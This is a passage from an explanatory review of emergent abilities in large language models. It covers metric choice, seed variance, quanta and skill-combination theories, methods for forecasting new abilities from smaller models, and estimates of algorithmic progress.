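Wei accepts the mathematics but disputes its importance. Quanta Magazine illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum 100 + 278, where 376 is a much better answer than −9.34. Wei counters with 15 + 23, where the user wants 38 and a model that answers 37 has failed. For many tasks, exact match measures what people want from the model, so a sudden jump in the score is also a sudden jump in the model's usefulness.

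Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares sudden jumps in benchmark scores to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height reaches about a metre. Reasoning tasks are similar because a model has to get many steps right in sequence, and one error can ruin the steps that follow.

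Longer tasks make the effect more extreme. With a hundred steps, accuracy of 0.9 per step gives a success rate of about 0.003%. At 0.99 it is 37%, and at 0.999 it is 90%. That last improvement adds less than one point to per-step accuracy and would hardly show on a chart of average scores, yet the model goes from usually failing the task to usually completing it. For a developer worried about misuse, the success rate matters more when a harmful task works only if every step does. Per-step accuracy is the better warning when partial success is also harmful. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on what people value.

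Critics also object that a smooth metric chosen after a jump doesn't help predict the jump. Wei agreed that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it could predict when exact-match scores would rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense, because the Stanford paper doesn't predict which metrics will show a jump or when.

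The objection is weaker for simple tasks. The length of a sum's answer is known in advance, so a researcher could measure accuracy per digit in small models, extrapolate it and calculate when complete answers should become common. But a program has many correct versions, so there is no single string of tokens to score against. Windows on Theory makes the related point that we often can't break a complex task into predictable parts until someone has solved it. Researchers have since tested several ways of predicting such scores from smaller models.

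### What complexity science means by emergence

Krakauer and colleagues, who work on complex systems, object to the word "emergence". In their field, it means that a system reorganises, suddenly or gradually, in a way that allows a new, simpler description to predict its behaviour without the microscopic detail. The standard example is a fluid, whose flow engineers can describe using bulk properties such as pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules.

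They list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present:

- The parts form a new organisation as their number grows, and it has a simpler description.
- The system changes rapidly at a critical point, as in a phase transition, and again needs a new description.
- It builds compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It finds a small set of basic elements from which it can encode regularities.
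- It can apply what it learned on one task to different ones.

A jump in accuracy alone shows none of these. An unfinished program may fail until the programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly, but that isn't emergence. The comparison with water freezing is also loose, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" covers billions of interacting parameters and a vast body of human text. Claims of emergence also need stronger evidence because of that text. A crystal's complex properties arise from simple parts following simple rules, but a language model absorbs a great deal of structure from its training data, so training may have built an impressive ability piece by piece.

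Their best candidates for emergence in language models come from studying the models' internal workings. One is a small transformer, trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, that seemed to develop an internal representation of the board. This involved no increase in scale, and later work suggested that the representation may have been a large collection of separate rules of thumb. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopted the stricter standard in their survey of the field, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, and concluded that most of the 137 listed abilities have not been tested against it.

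The objection is relevant to how far an ability extends. A model that has formed a compact internal method for addition should cope with sums unlike those in its training data, while one that has memorised many special cases may not, even if the two have identical benchmark curves. The objection is not directly relevant to whether larger models bring surprises, because an ability can fail all five conditions and still matter a great deal to whoever decides on release.

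### What benchmark curves can settle

Score curves within one model family show which models pass a given test. Both sides agree that large models can do things smaller ones can't. To tell a sudden rise from a gradual one, researchers need closely spaced model sizes, large tests and a continuous score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks, such as scoring easy and hard questions separately, since an average over both can hide smoother progress within each group. It also recommends testing with and without examples in the prompt, because a larger model may simply be better at using them.

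Comparing model families has the same weakness as comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3, because the models differ in more than size. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. PaLM also used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and architectural differences as possible reasons, but nobody had retrained the models to separate these causes because it would have cost too much. Later methods can also lower a threshold. One team found that instruction tuning made models of up to 8 billion parameters worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at 68 billion. Another soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The thresholds therefore depend on how a model is built and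 trained and on the test used, and a rule based on parameter counts alone would miss smaller models with the same abilities.

Flat curves are even harder to interpret. In 2022 no model beat chance on any of 45 BIG-bench tasks, including Python programming challenges, Sudoku and finding checkmate in one move. Later models routinely write working Python, but developers had changed much more than scale by then. In 2022 a flat curve could have meant that the next generation of models would have the ability, that the ability needed a new method, or that the scoring method did not detect progress.

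## Controlled training experiments and theories of sudden abilities

Published benchmark curves mostly come from models that a company trained once, at great cost and for other purposes. To find out what makes an ability appear, researchers need to train models themselves, varying one thing at a time while keeping nearly everything else fixed. They can afford this only at modest scale. The models in these experiments range from a few million parameters or fewer to 32 billion.

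### Different sizes, same loss

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokeniser and architecture. They plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on six English and six Chinese datasets.

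Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Compute predicted scores less well. When the team plotted scores against compute, the three models fell on separate curves for most tasks. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, largely followed the same curves of score against loss as the first three.

On eight datasets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated datasets would be, because the Chinese word problems are a translation of the English ones and C-Eval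 contains much the same kind of exam question as MMLU.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain this bend, which remained when Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability a model gave to the correct option. The Brier score was harder to interpret because it improved even before the threshold, but some of that improvement has nothing to do with answering questions. On four-option questions with correct answers spread evenly across the options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages a Brier score of 1.5, summed over the options. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 counts as progress, and the models got there at about the same loss of 2.2.

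The team suspects that the same thing happened on the BIG-bench tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps disappear by using the Brier score. It calculates that only the largest model on those charts beat an uninformed guesser, but this result depends on a guess about how Schaeffer's team scaled the score.

If the loss determines when an ability appears, a threshold in model size is a side effect. With the amount of data fixed, the loss is roughly L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. An ability that appears once the loss drops below η therefore appears when

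N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

More training data lowers L∞, which widens the gap between η and L∞ and reduces the number of parameters needed. If α were 1/3 and extra data widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3, a model 70% smaller would reach the threshold. In the experiment, models with 6 billion parameters were still close to guessing on the four hard datasets after up to 250 billion tokens, but the 6-billion-parameter model whose training continued to 3 trillion tokens passed the threshold.

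So a smaller model can gain the same ability by training for longer, but only up to a point. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with N parameters can't get below a loss of E + A/N^α even with unlimited data. If an ability requires a lower loss, the developer needs a larger model or a better training recipe.

The 2.2 threshold depends on this team's text and tokeniser, so it isn't general. The finding also doesn't show that every way of lowering the loss brings the same abilities. Du and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues, who changed the training text and found that low perplexity didn't always bring good results from prompts with examples. They also cite Tay and colleagues, who found that models with different architectures can have the same pretraining loss and perform differently after fine-tuning. Two model families from other developers, LLaMA and Pythia, mostly showed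 the same link between loss and scores on easier tests. Neither could confirm the tipping point, because the largest Pythia model doesn't beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and LLaMA's developers hadn't published the necessary curves.

### Same recipe, different random seeds

The random seed, a number the programmer sets before training, determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training text. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a finding that changing a single starting parameter by about 10^−10 can change the results as much as randomly choosing all of them again.

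In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured how much this luck matters. They trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed. The training problems used numbers of up to 35 digits and the test problems used 40-digit numbers, so a model had to learn a procedure that works on longer numbers than it had seen.

At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models solving a good share of the longer problems and others hardly any. The smallest models all failed. Successful models first appeared, quite abruptly, at three layers in one series and at two attention heads (parallel units that each select earlier tokens to use) per layer in another. The share of successful models then rose gradually with size. The most common result jumped only later, when success became more likely than failure.

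This is a problem for anyone who trains only one model per size, as almost everyone does with large models. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 48% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a jump. There is a 32% chance that both fail, a 12% chance that both succeed and an 8% chance that only the smaller one succeeds. The researcher couldn't tell from any of these results that the success rate had tripled.

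Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast on a counting task, where the same data and settings produced a sudden jump with one seed and an almost linear rise with another. Average accuracy even fell over a range of widths before rising again, because fewer runs succeeded in that range, although the successful ones kept improving.

The addition models still split into two clusters when the team replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token of the answer, a metric that changes smoothly as a model improves.

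Training hundreds of large models from scratch would have cost too much, so for MMLU the team took two models from Qwen2.5, an open-weights family. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, up to 80 times, and trained each version further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the versions with 0.5 billion parameters split into one group scoring near 0% and another scoring 25% (the level expected from guessing) or above. The versions with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or more. The split mainly separated models that had learned to answer in the required format from those that hadn't, so it is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning. The models' loss on the MMLU answers was also clustered, but their overall training loss formed a single smooth group and did not reveal the split.

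The team found a cleaner example in grammar. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model has to move the auxiliary of the main clause: "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The team trained 80 models of each size on artificial English sentences that favoured the correct rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70% correct. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

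These results seem to conflict with the finding that the loss nearly determines the score, but they may not contradict it.

Both can be true, because MMLU and GSM8K average over thousands of questions that draw on many skills, and good and bad luck on separate skills may largely cancel out. This doesn't happen in a test of one narrow skill. Du and colleagues also don't report repeat runs with different seeds, so their data couldn't have revealed clusters.

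### What changes inside a model

Luck also affects when a model learns something. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Pythia's developers published copies of the models saved throughout training, so the team could look for when a model first predicted the right next token. One task was to repeat a string from earlier in the prompt.

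The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. The timing varied by seed, but the jump came earlier on average in larger models. All ten models succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some of the smaller ones never did. Because probability is continuous, an all-or-nothing metric can't explain the jump.

Looking for the cause, the team found that before the leap, the relevant attention heads spread their attention almost evenly over the prompt. Afterwards, one focused on the previous token and another on the token to copy. When the researchers transplanted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later version of the model into the earlier one, the earlier version gained most of the ability, so it had evidently already learned everything else it needed. This meets one of the tests that Berti and colleagues propose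 for genuine emergence, that intervening on a small internal mechanism should change the behaviour.

To see why such patterns are hard to find, Baherwani and colleagues trained models on artificial puzzles with a known correct pattern. In one puzzle, the rule stayed the same while the input grew longer, and at the greatest length no model made progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged a model's attention toward the right places, it learned almost at once. Adding attention heads also sped up learning, possibly because each head is another chance to find the pattern.

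On this account, a larger model learns sooner because it searches more effectively, and a better method might help a small model learn sooner too. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that replaces attention with a learned mixing of positions that is the same for every input, learned one puzzle about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on another. These findings all come from elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the team leaves open whether they apply to more sophisticated abilities.

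*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports an abrupt change in a model with only 3.6 million parameters, trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. Early in training, the model's output turned from fragments into coherent words. Average word length, the number of correct and incorrect words, and the variety of the vocabulary shifted together at that point, as did how the word statistics compared with a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events follow. The loss curves showed no visible break.

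Hong and Hong chose continuous measures to answer the metric objection, but the objection still applies to their count of correct words, since a single wrong character makes the whole word count as wrong. They also studied only one small model, trained on one small body of text. Their result suggests that abrupt change doesn't require a large model, but it can't show whether a larger model would change earlier.

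### The effect of prompts and instruction tuning

Berti and colleagues note that some people use "emergent abilities" to mean in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If this ability grows with model size, scores on many unrelated tests can rise together, and a long list of emergent abilities may partly be this one ability counted several times.

This can't be the whole explanation for the tipping points at a loss of 2.2. The reading test RACE also uses multiple-choice questions with examples in the prompt, yet scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues think MMLU behaves differently because it is harder and requires broader knowledge.

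Instruction tuning creates a similar problem for comparisons. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares base models with instruction-tuned ones on several groups of tasks, including BIG-bench tasks considered emergent. On one of these, a logical deduction task where guessing gives 20%, a base model scored 18% and a model tuned on the FLAN instruction dataset scored 28%. On MNLI, where the model judges how two sentences are related, the base model scored 32%, about the level of guessing, and the tuned model scored 74%.

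Instruction tuning changes a model's parameters but doesn't have to make the model larger. Comparing a small base model with a large tuned one would therefore make an effect of tuning look like an effect of size. A base model's low score is also hard to interpret, because if the model does better after tuning, the tuning may have taught it the skill or may have brought out something it had already learned.

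### A theory of skills learned one at a time

Single skills can appear abruptly while the overall loss falls smoothly, provided there are enough of them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) sets out its three hypotheses:

1. A network learns discrete units of computation, or "quanta", each of which reduces the loss.
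2. It learns the most useful quanta first.
3. The frequency with which predictions need a quantum falls as a power law down the list.

The scaling law follows in a few steps, which *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) summarises in an appendix. Number the quanta from the most to the least used, and let the frequency of quantum k be proportional to k^−(1+α). A model that has learned the first n still does worse whenever a prediction needs one of the others. If every quantum saves the same amount of loss each time it is used, adding up the remaining frequencies gives

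extra loss ∝ n^−α.

When α = 1, for example, the quanta after the tenth account for 5.8% of all use, those after the hundredth for 0.6%, and those after the thousandth for 0.06%. Learning ten times as many quanta therefore cuts the extra loss by a factor of ten. The hundredth quantum alone accounts for only 0.006% of use, so a model could go from never solving a certain kind of problem to always solving it with barely any change in the loss curve.

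If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the extra loss falls as N^−α, which is the form of Kaplan and colleagues' law.

For data, suppose a model can learn a quantum only if at least τ tokens in the text use it. The number of tokens that use quantum n is proportional to D × n^−(1+α). Setting this equal to τ gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)), so the extra loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). Parameters and data therefore both limit the number of skills a model can learn. If the text contains too few examples of the rarer skills, neither more parameters nor repeated passes over the same text will help.

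Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted power law on toy datasets. For language models, they automatically sorted predictions into skills using gradients, which show how each prediction would adjust the parameters. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow a power law with an exponent that matches the scaling law.

Other checks of the quanta theory have been mixed. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training time. The paper's rival Domino model predicts equal exponents and seems closer to published results, though it doesn't fully describe scaling either. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), the quanta theory attributes the order in which skills appear to frequency, while the Domino model attributes it to imbalance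 between tasks or to skills that build on one another.

The Pythia results support the idea that abrupt steps add up to a smooth curve, and Baherwani and colleagues present them that way. But the results also show that models don't learn skills in a strict order. Two models of the same size, trained on the same text, can learn a skill at very different times, and one may never learn it. Frequency therefore determines the average order at best. To predict a particular ability, a researcher would also have to know which quanta it requires and how often the training text uses them.

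### A theory of combined skills

Many tasks need several skills at once. Arora and Goyal (2023) argue in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that a lower loss raises a model's competence on combinations of skills as well as on single ones. They assume the scaling law, which Michaud and colleagues try to explain, and work out what follows from it.

In a simplified version of the reasoning, each piece of text draws on a few skills chosen at random. A model fails on a fraction θ of the pieces, and θ shrinks as the loss falls. Because the skills are mixed at random, the failures are spread across many skills, and the failure rate for most skills can't be far above θ. If two pieces are joined into one task, the model fails only if it fails on at least one of them, so its failure rate is at most 2θ. For k pieces, it is at most kθ.

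If θ is 4%, the limit for pairs is 8%. Once the loss has fallen enough to halve θ, the limit for pairs is 4%, the same as it was for single pieces before. Models thus learn to combine skills some time after they learn the single skills, and this requires no separate breakthrough. They will learn tasks that need many skills late, which fits BIG-bench, where breakthroughs were common on tasks with several steps.

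The theory implies that models can go beyond their training data. A thousand skills form about 500,000 pairs, but more than 8 trillion groups of five. No training text could illustrate more than a small share of those groups, so a model that is competent on most of them must be combining skills in ways that its training text does not illustrate.

Some evidence supports the predicted order. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites Liu and colleagues (2026), who found that language models master component tasks before the composite ones. However, any theory in which complex tasks build on simple ones, including the domino account, would predict this. A more demanding test would use combinations missing from the training text and check whether, when θ halves, success on pairs reaches the level that single skills had before the halving.

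The weakest step is the assumption that a combination of skills is no harder than its parts. Real tasks often require one skill to work on the output of another, rather than two skills to handle separate pieces of text side by side. The counting experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how large that difference can be. Their one-layer models counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but none, at any width, could apply the same procedure to sequences twice as long.

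## Attempts to predict new abilities from smaller models

The theories of quanta and combined skills suggest the order in which abilities should appear, but not how large a model must be to have a particular ability. A developer that can predict an ability can decide on safeguards and access before starting a large training run. Otherwise, it has to build the model first and then test it, as some laws now require.

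*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described the difficulty early on. The loss falls so regularly that developers can work out what a given improvement will cost, which makes large models a safer investment. But specific abilities, including harmful ones, can appear without warning. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a particular day. Its examples include GPT-3's arithmetic and a family of Google models that write programs. The share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after rising very little over the previous hundredfold increase.

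Ganguli and colleagues also point out that people can type anything into a language model, so an ability may stay unknown until someone happens to ask for it. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found ways to make it discuss any topic. Extrapolating test scores can't reveal such an ability, because somebody has to choose a test for it first.

### GPT-4's loss and coding score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts, including one of GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

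The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for a short Python program. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and measured the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that work. It found that

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k).

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a similar formula from the scaling law by multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, as Schaeffer and colleagues did. If the loss on each token i falls towards zero as cᵢN^(−α), the chance of a correct answer is exp(−cN^(−α)), where c is the sum of the cᵢ. The derivation assumes that one correct answer is far more probable than all the others, which is doubtful for programs.

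Suppose a small model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of its pass rate. The pass rate then rises from 0.1% to 3.2%, then 18%, then 42%. On a benchmark that allows one attempt, the small model would almost certainly fail, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly in larger models. A researcher who let small models try thousands of times could have predicted it. This partly answers Wei's doubts about predicting exact-match scores from a smooth measure.

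However, the method works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally. OpenAI couldn't estimate very low pass rates, so it used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. It left the 15 hardest problems, where a surprise was most likely, out of the forecast and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI published the curve for the third-easiest group and reported that the forecasts for the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

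OpenAI also names a task, Hindsight Neglect, where extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction of change. The model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that good bets win and bad bets lose in all the worked examples, but in the test question a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

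### Fine-tuning small models to see an ability early

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the harder case, where every available model is still close to guessing. They used copies of the open-weights OpenLLaMA models (3, 7 and 13 billion parameters) saved during training. As Du and colleagues had found, accuracy began to rise only once the pretraining loss had fallen to a certain level. Fine-tuning on examples of the task made the rise begin at a higher loss, in a weaker model, and with more examples it began at a higher loss still.

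The team could therefore fine-tune a weak model on different amounts of data and see where the rise began each time. They fitted these starting points with

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where E is the loss at which the rise begins and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

To test the formula, the team fitted it using only the 3-billion-parameter model and compared its forecasts with the results of the two larger models. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss, which was the team's criterion for success. The team then removed the later copies of the small model to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the forecast succeeded using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (judging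 whether a sentence is grammatical) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

A factor of four is much less than the step between model generations. An OpenAI speaker quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a talk about that model, says the company treated each whole-number step in GPT versions as roughly a hundredfold increase. Snell and colleagues say their results fall far short of OpenAI's coding forecast, which covered a factor of a thousand.

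The margin of 0.1 is also wide. The team tried the method on APPS, a difficult coding benchmark where the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that performance would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they estimated would take roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, if the rise began at a loss 0.1 lower than predicted, reaching it would take a model more than twice as large. They had no model of the predicted size to test the forecast.

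The method also needs training examples. For a harmful ability, a developer would have to collect examples of the harm and deliberately train a model on them. The team expects fine-tuning to work less well for agents, which may have to combine many skills.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined how a model's probabilities become a multiple-choice score. They tested five families of open models on twelve benchmarks and analysed each question separately. For about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When they measured the correct answer's share of the probability given to all the listed options, only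 about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

To forecast a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, a researcher has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, as well as that of the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.6. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out these effects.

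The Brier score didn't solve the prediction problem, although jumps had disappeared when Schaeffer's earlier paper measured performance with it. A score can rise smoothly and still be hard to predict. The team suggests forecasting the probability a model assigns to every wrong option on every question, but doesn't know whether this is feasible.

### A forecast step by step

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted the scores of two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. They based their predictions on 16 small models with the same architecture and data mixture. These ranged across four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the team trained each size separately on 1, 2, 5 and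 10 times the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models.

The forecast for each benchmark takes three steps:

1. Measure each small model's task loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. Fit these losses with the formula for parameters and tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues used for ordinary text.
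2. Collect task loss and accuracy from about 1,400 saved copies of the small models and fit an S-shaped curve, Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b. It is flat near chance when the loss is high and levels off again when the loss is low.
3. Put the large model's parameters and tokens into the first formula to get its task loss, and put that loss into the second formula to get its accuracy.

On four benchmarks, including MMLU, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points for both models. The average error over all eight benchmarks was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. When the team skipped the middle step and predicted accuracy directly from parameter and token counts, the average error was over 30 points. The 13-billion-parameter model had used about 200 times as much compute as the largest of the 16 smaller models, so the method extrapolated quite far.

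Accounting for wrong options didn't always help. Replacing the task loss with one that included them raised the relative error on MMLU from about 1% to about 20%.

The choice of tests made prediction easier, though. Bhagia and colleagues excluded two benchmarks because the results were too noisy. They also compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of asking the model to choose a letter, because models can't answer by letter until they have several billion parameters. So the method predicted accuracy on a version of the test where small models were already improving, and it doesn't predict when a model will be able to answer by letter.

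### How many tasks follow a regular trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved along the simple curve that researchers commonly use to extrapolate scores from the loss. Scores on the other 28 changed direction, were noisy, showed no trend, followed a breakthrough pattern or fell as models improved.

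The 39% partly reflects a strict definition of "regular". Lourie and colleagues count S-shaped curves as breakthroughs rather than as regular, although Bhagia and colleagues used such curves for their forecasts. One argument for the stricter count is that it is hard to tell from the flat beginning of an S-shaped curve where it will bend.

Trends also varied with details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one project but improved cleanly in another that used some of the same training text. The two projects differed in model architecture, prompts and the number of answer options. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better. A developer therefore has to check the trend in its own setup. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects and think better techniques may overcome some of these problems.

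### Forecasting methods in 2026

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, still calls the results mixed. Better metrics remove only some of the irregularity. The review does report one strong regularity. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the link Du and colleagues had identified between loss and ability also holds across architectures and tokenisers, as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

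The loss is much less useful for comparing models from different families. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.36 between the ranking of such models by loss and their ranking by performance. Their own measures, which use expert trajectories (records of how a capable solver works through a task), reached 0.81. With these measures, they also extrapolated a model's accuracy over an 18-fold increase in training compute with about half the error of other methods.

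Released models have usually been through post-training, which can change their scores a great deal. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how well the best post-trained models do for a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores of thousands of open models, then checked it against models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the 98% target.

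Advanced mathematics was the main exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% over the period they studied. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast based on model size alone would have missed most of these gains.

The evidence for their stability result is also limited. The team tested the curve only within the range of compute it had been fitted to, so the test doesn't show whether the curve holds for larger models. A flat line that ignored compute missed the target share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curve. For closed frontier models, Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The curve was similar to a more flexible one, but they didn't use it to predict later models' scores.

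Signs inside a model may give some warning during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. An attention head that focuses on the previous token, part of the mechanism that Baherwani and colleagues identified, developed one saved checkpoint before the models suddenly became able to copy repeated sequences. Researchers can use such a sign only if they already know the mechanism behind an ability, which is difficult for anything as complex as hacking.

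Frontier models don't forecast individual runs well either. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 tried to predict how the scores in a run would continue. Across eight data sources, neither did better than repeating the last score. Where scores stayed flat, both models predicted gains.

### Averages and single abilities

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they reduced their benchmark scores to three underlying factors. Together these factors explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute.

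The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The highest score on this index rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, and no new record beat the previous one by more than three points. This trend tracks progress over time and includes gains from better algorithms and post-training, so a developer can't use it to predict how much a given amount of extra compute will improve a model.

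How far ahead a single ability can be predicted depends on whether small models already show some of it. If they do, forecasts have worked across a hundredfold or even a thousandfold increase in compute. If they still score at chance, the longest successful forecast covered here spans about a fourfold increase, on a familiar benchmark with plenty of training examples. Release decisions often depend on a single ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and a good forecast of average performance doesn't show whether a model will have it.

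## How much of the progress came from algorithms

Language models have improved partly because developers used more compute and partly because they learned to use it more efficiently. A chart of scores by release date mixes the two causes. To separate them, researchers calculate a new method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same result. If an old method needs 2 × 10^21 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10^21, the gain is 2.

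In this literature, "algorithm" usually means everything about training except the amount of compute. That includes new architectures, better optimisers and, in some studies, cleaner training text. Howard meant something narrower when he wrote that GPT-2 contained no real algorithmic leap, so a large "algorithmic" gain doesn't necessarily contradict him.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each they had the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the publication date and the loss on one of three standard test texts. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss and replaced parameters and data with "effective" amounts that grow with the publication year Y:

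N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

A later model therefore counts as if it were larger and trained on more text than it really was. The team estimated the growth rates a and b from the data. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives an algorithmic efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Compute budgets grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives an increase in "effective compute" of more than 10 orders of magnitude, with about 4.3 from algorithms and 6 from physical compute.

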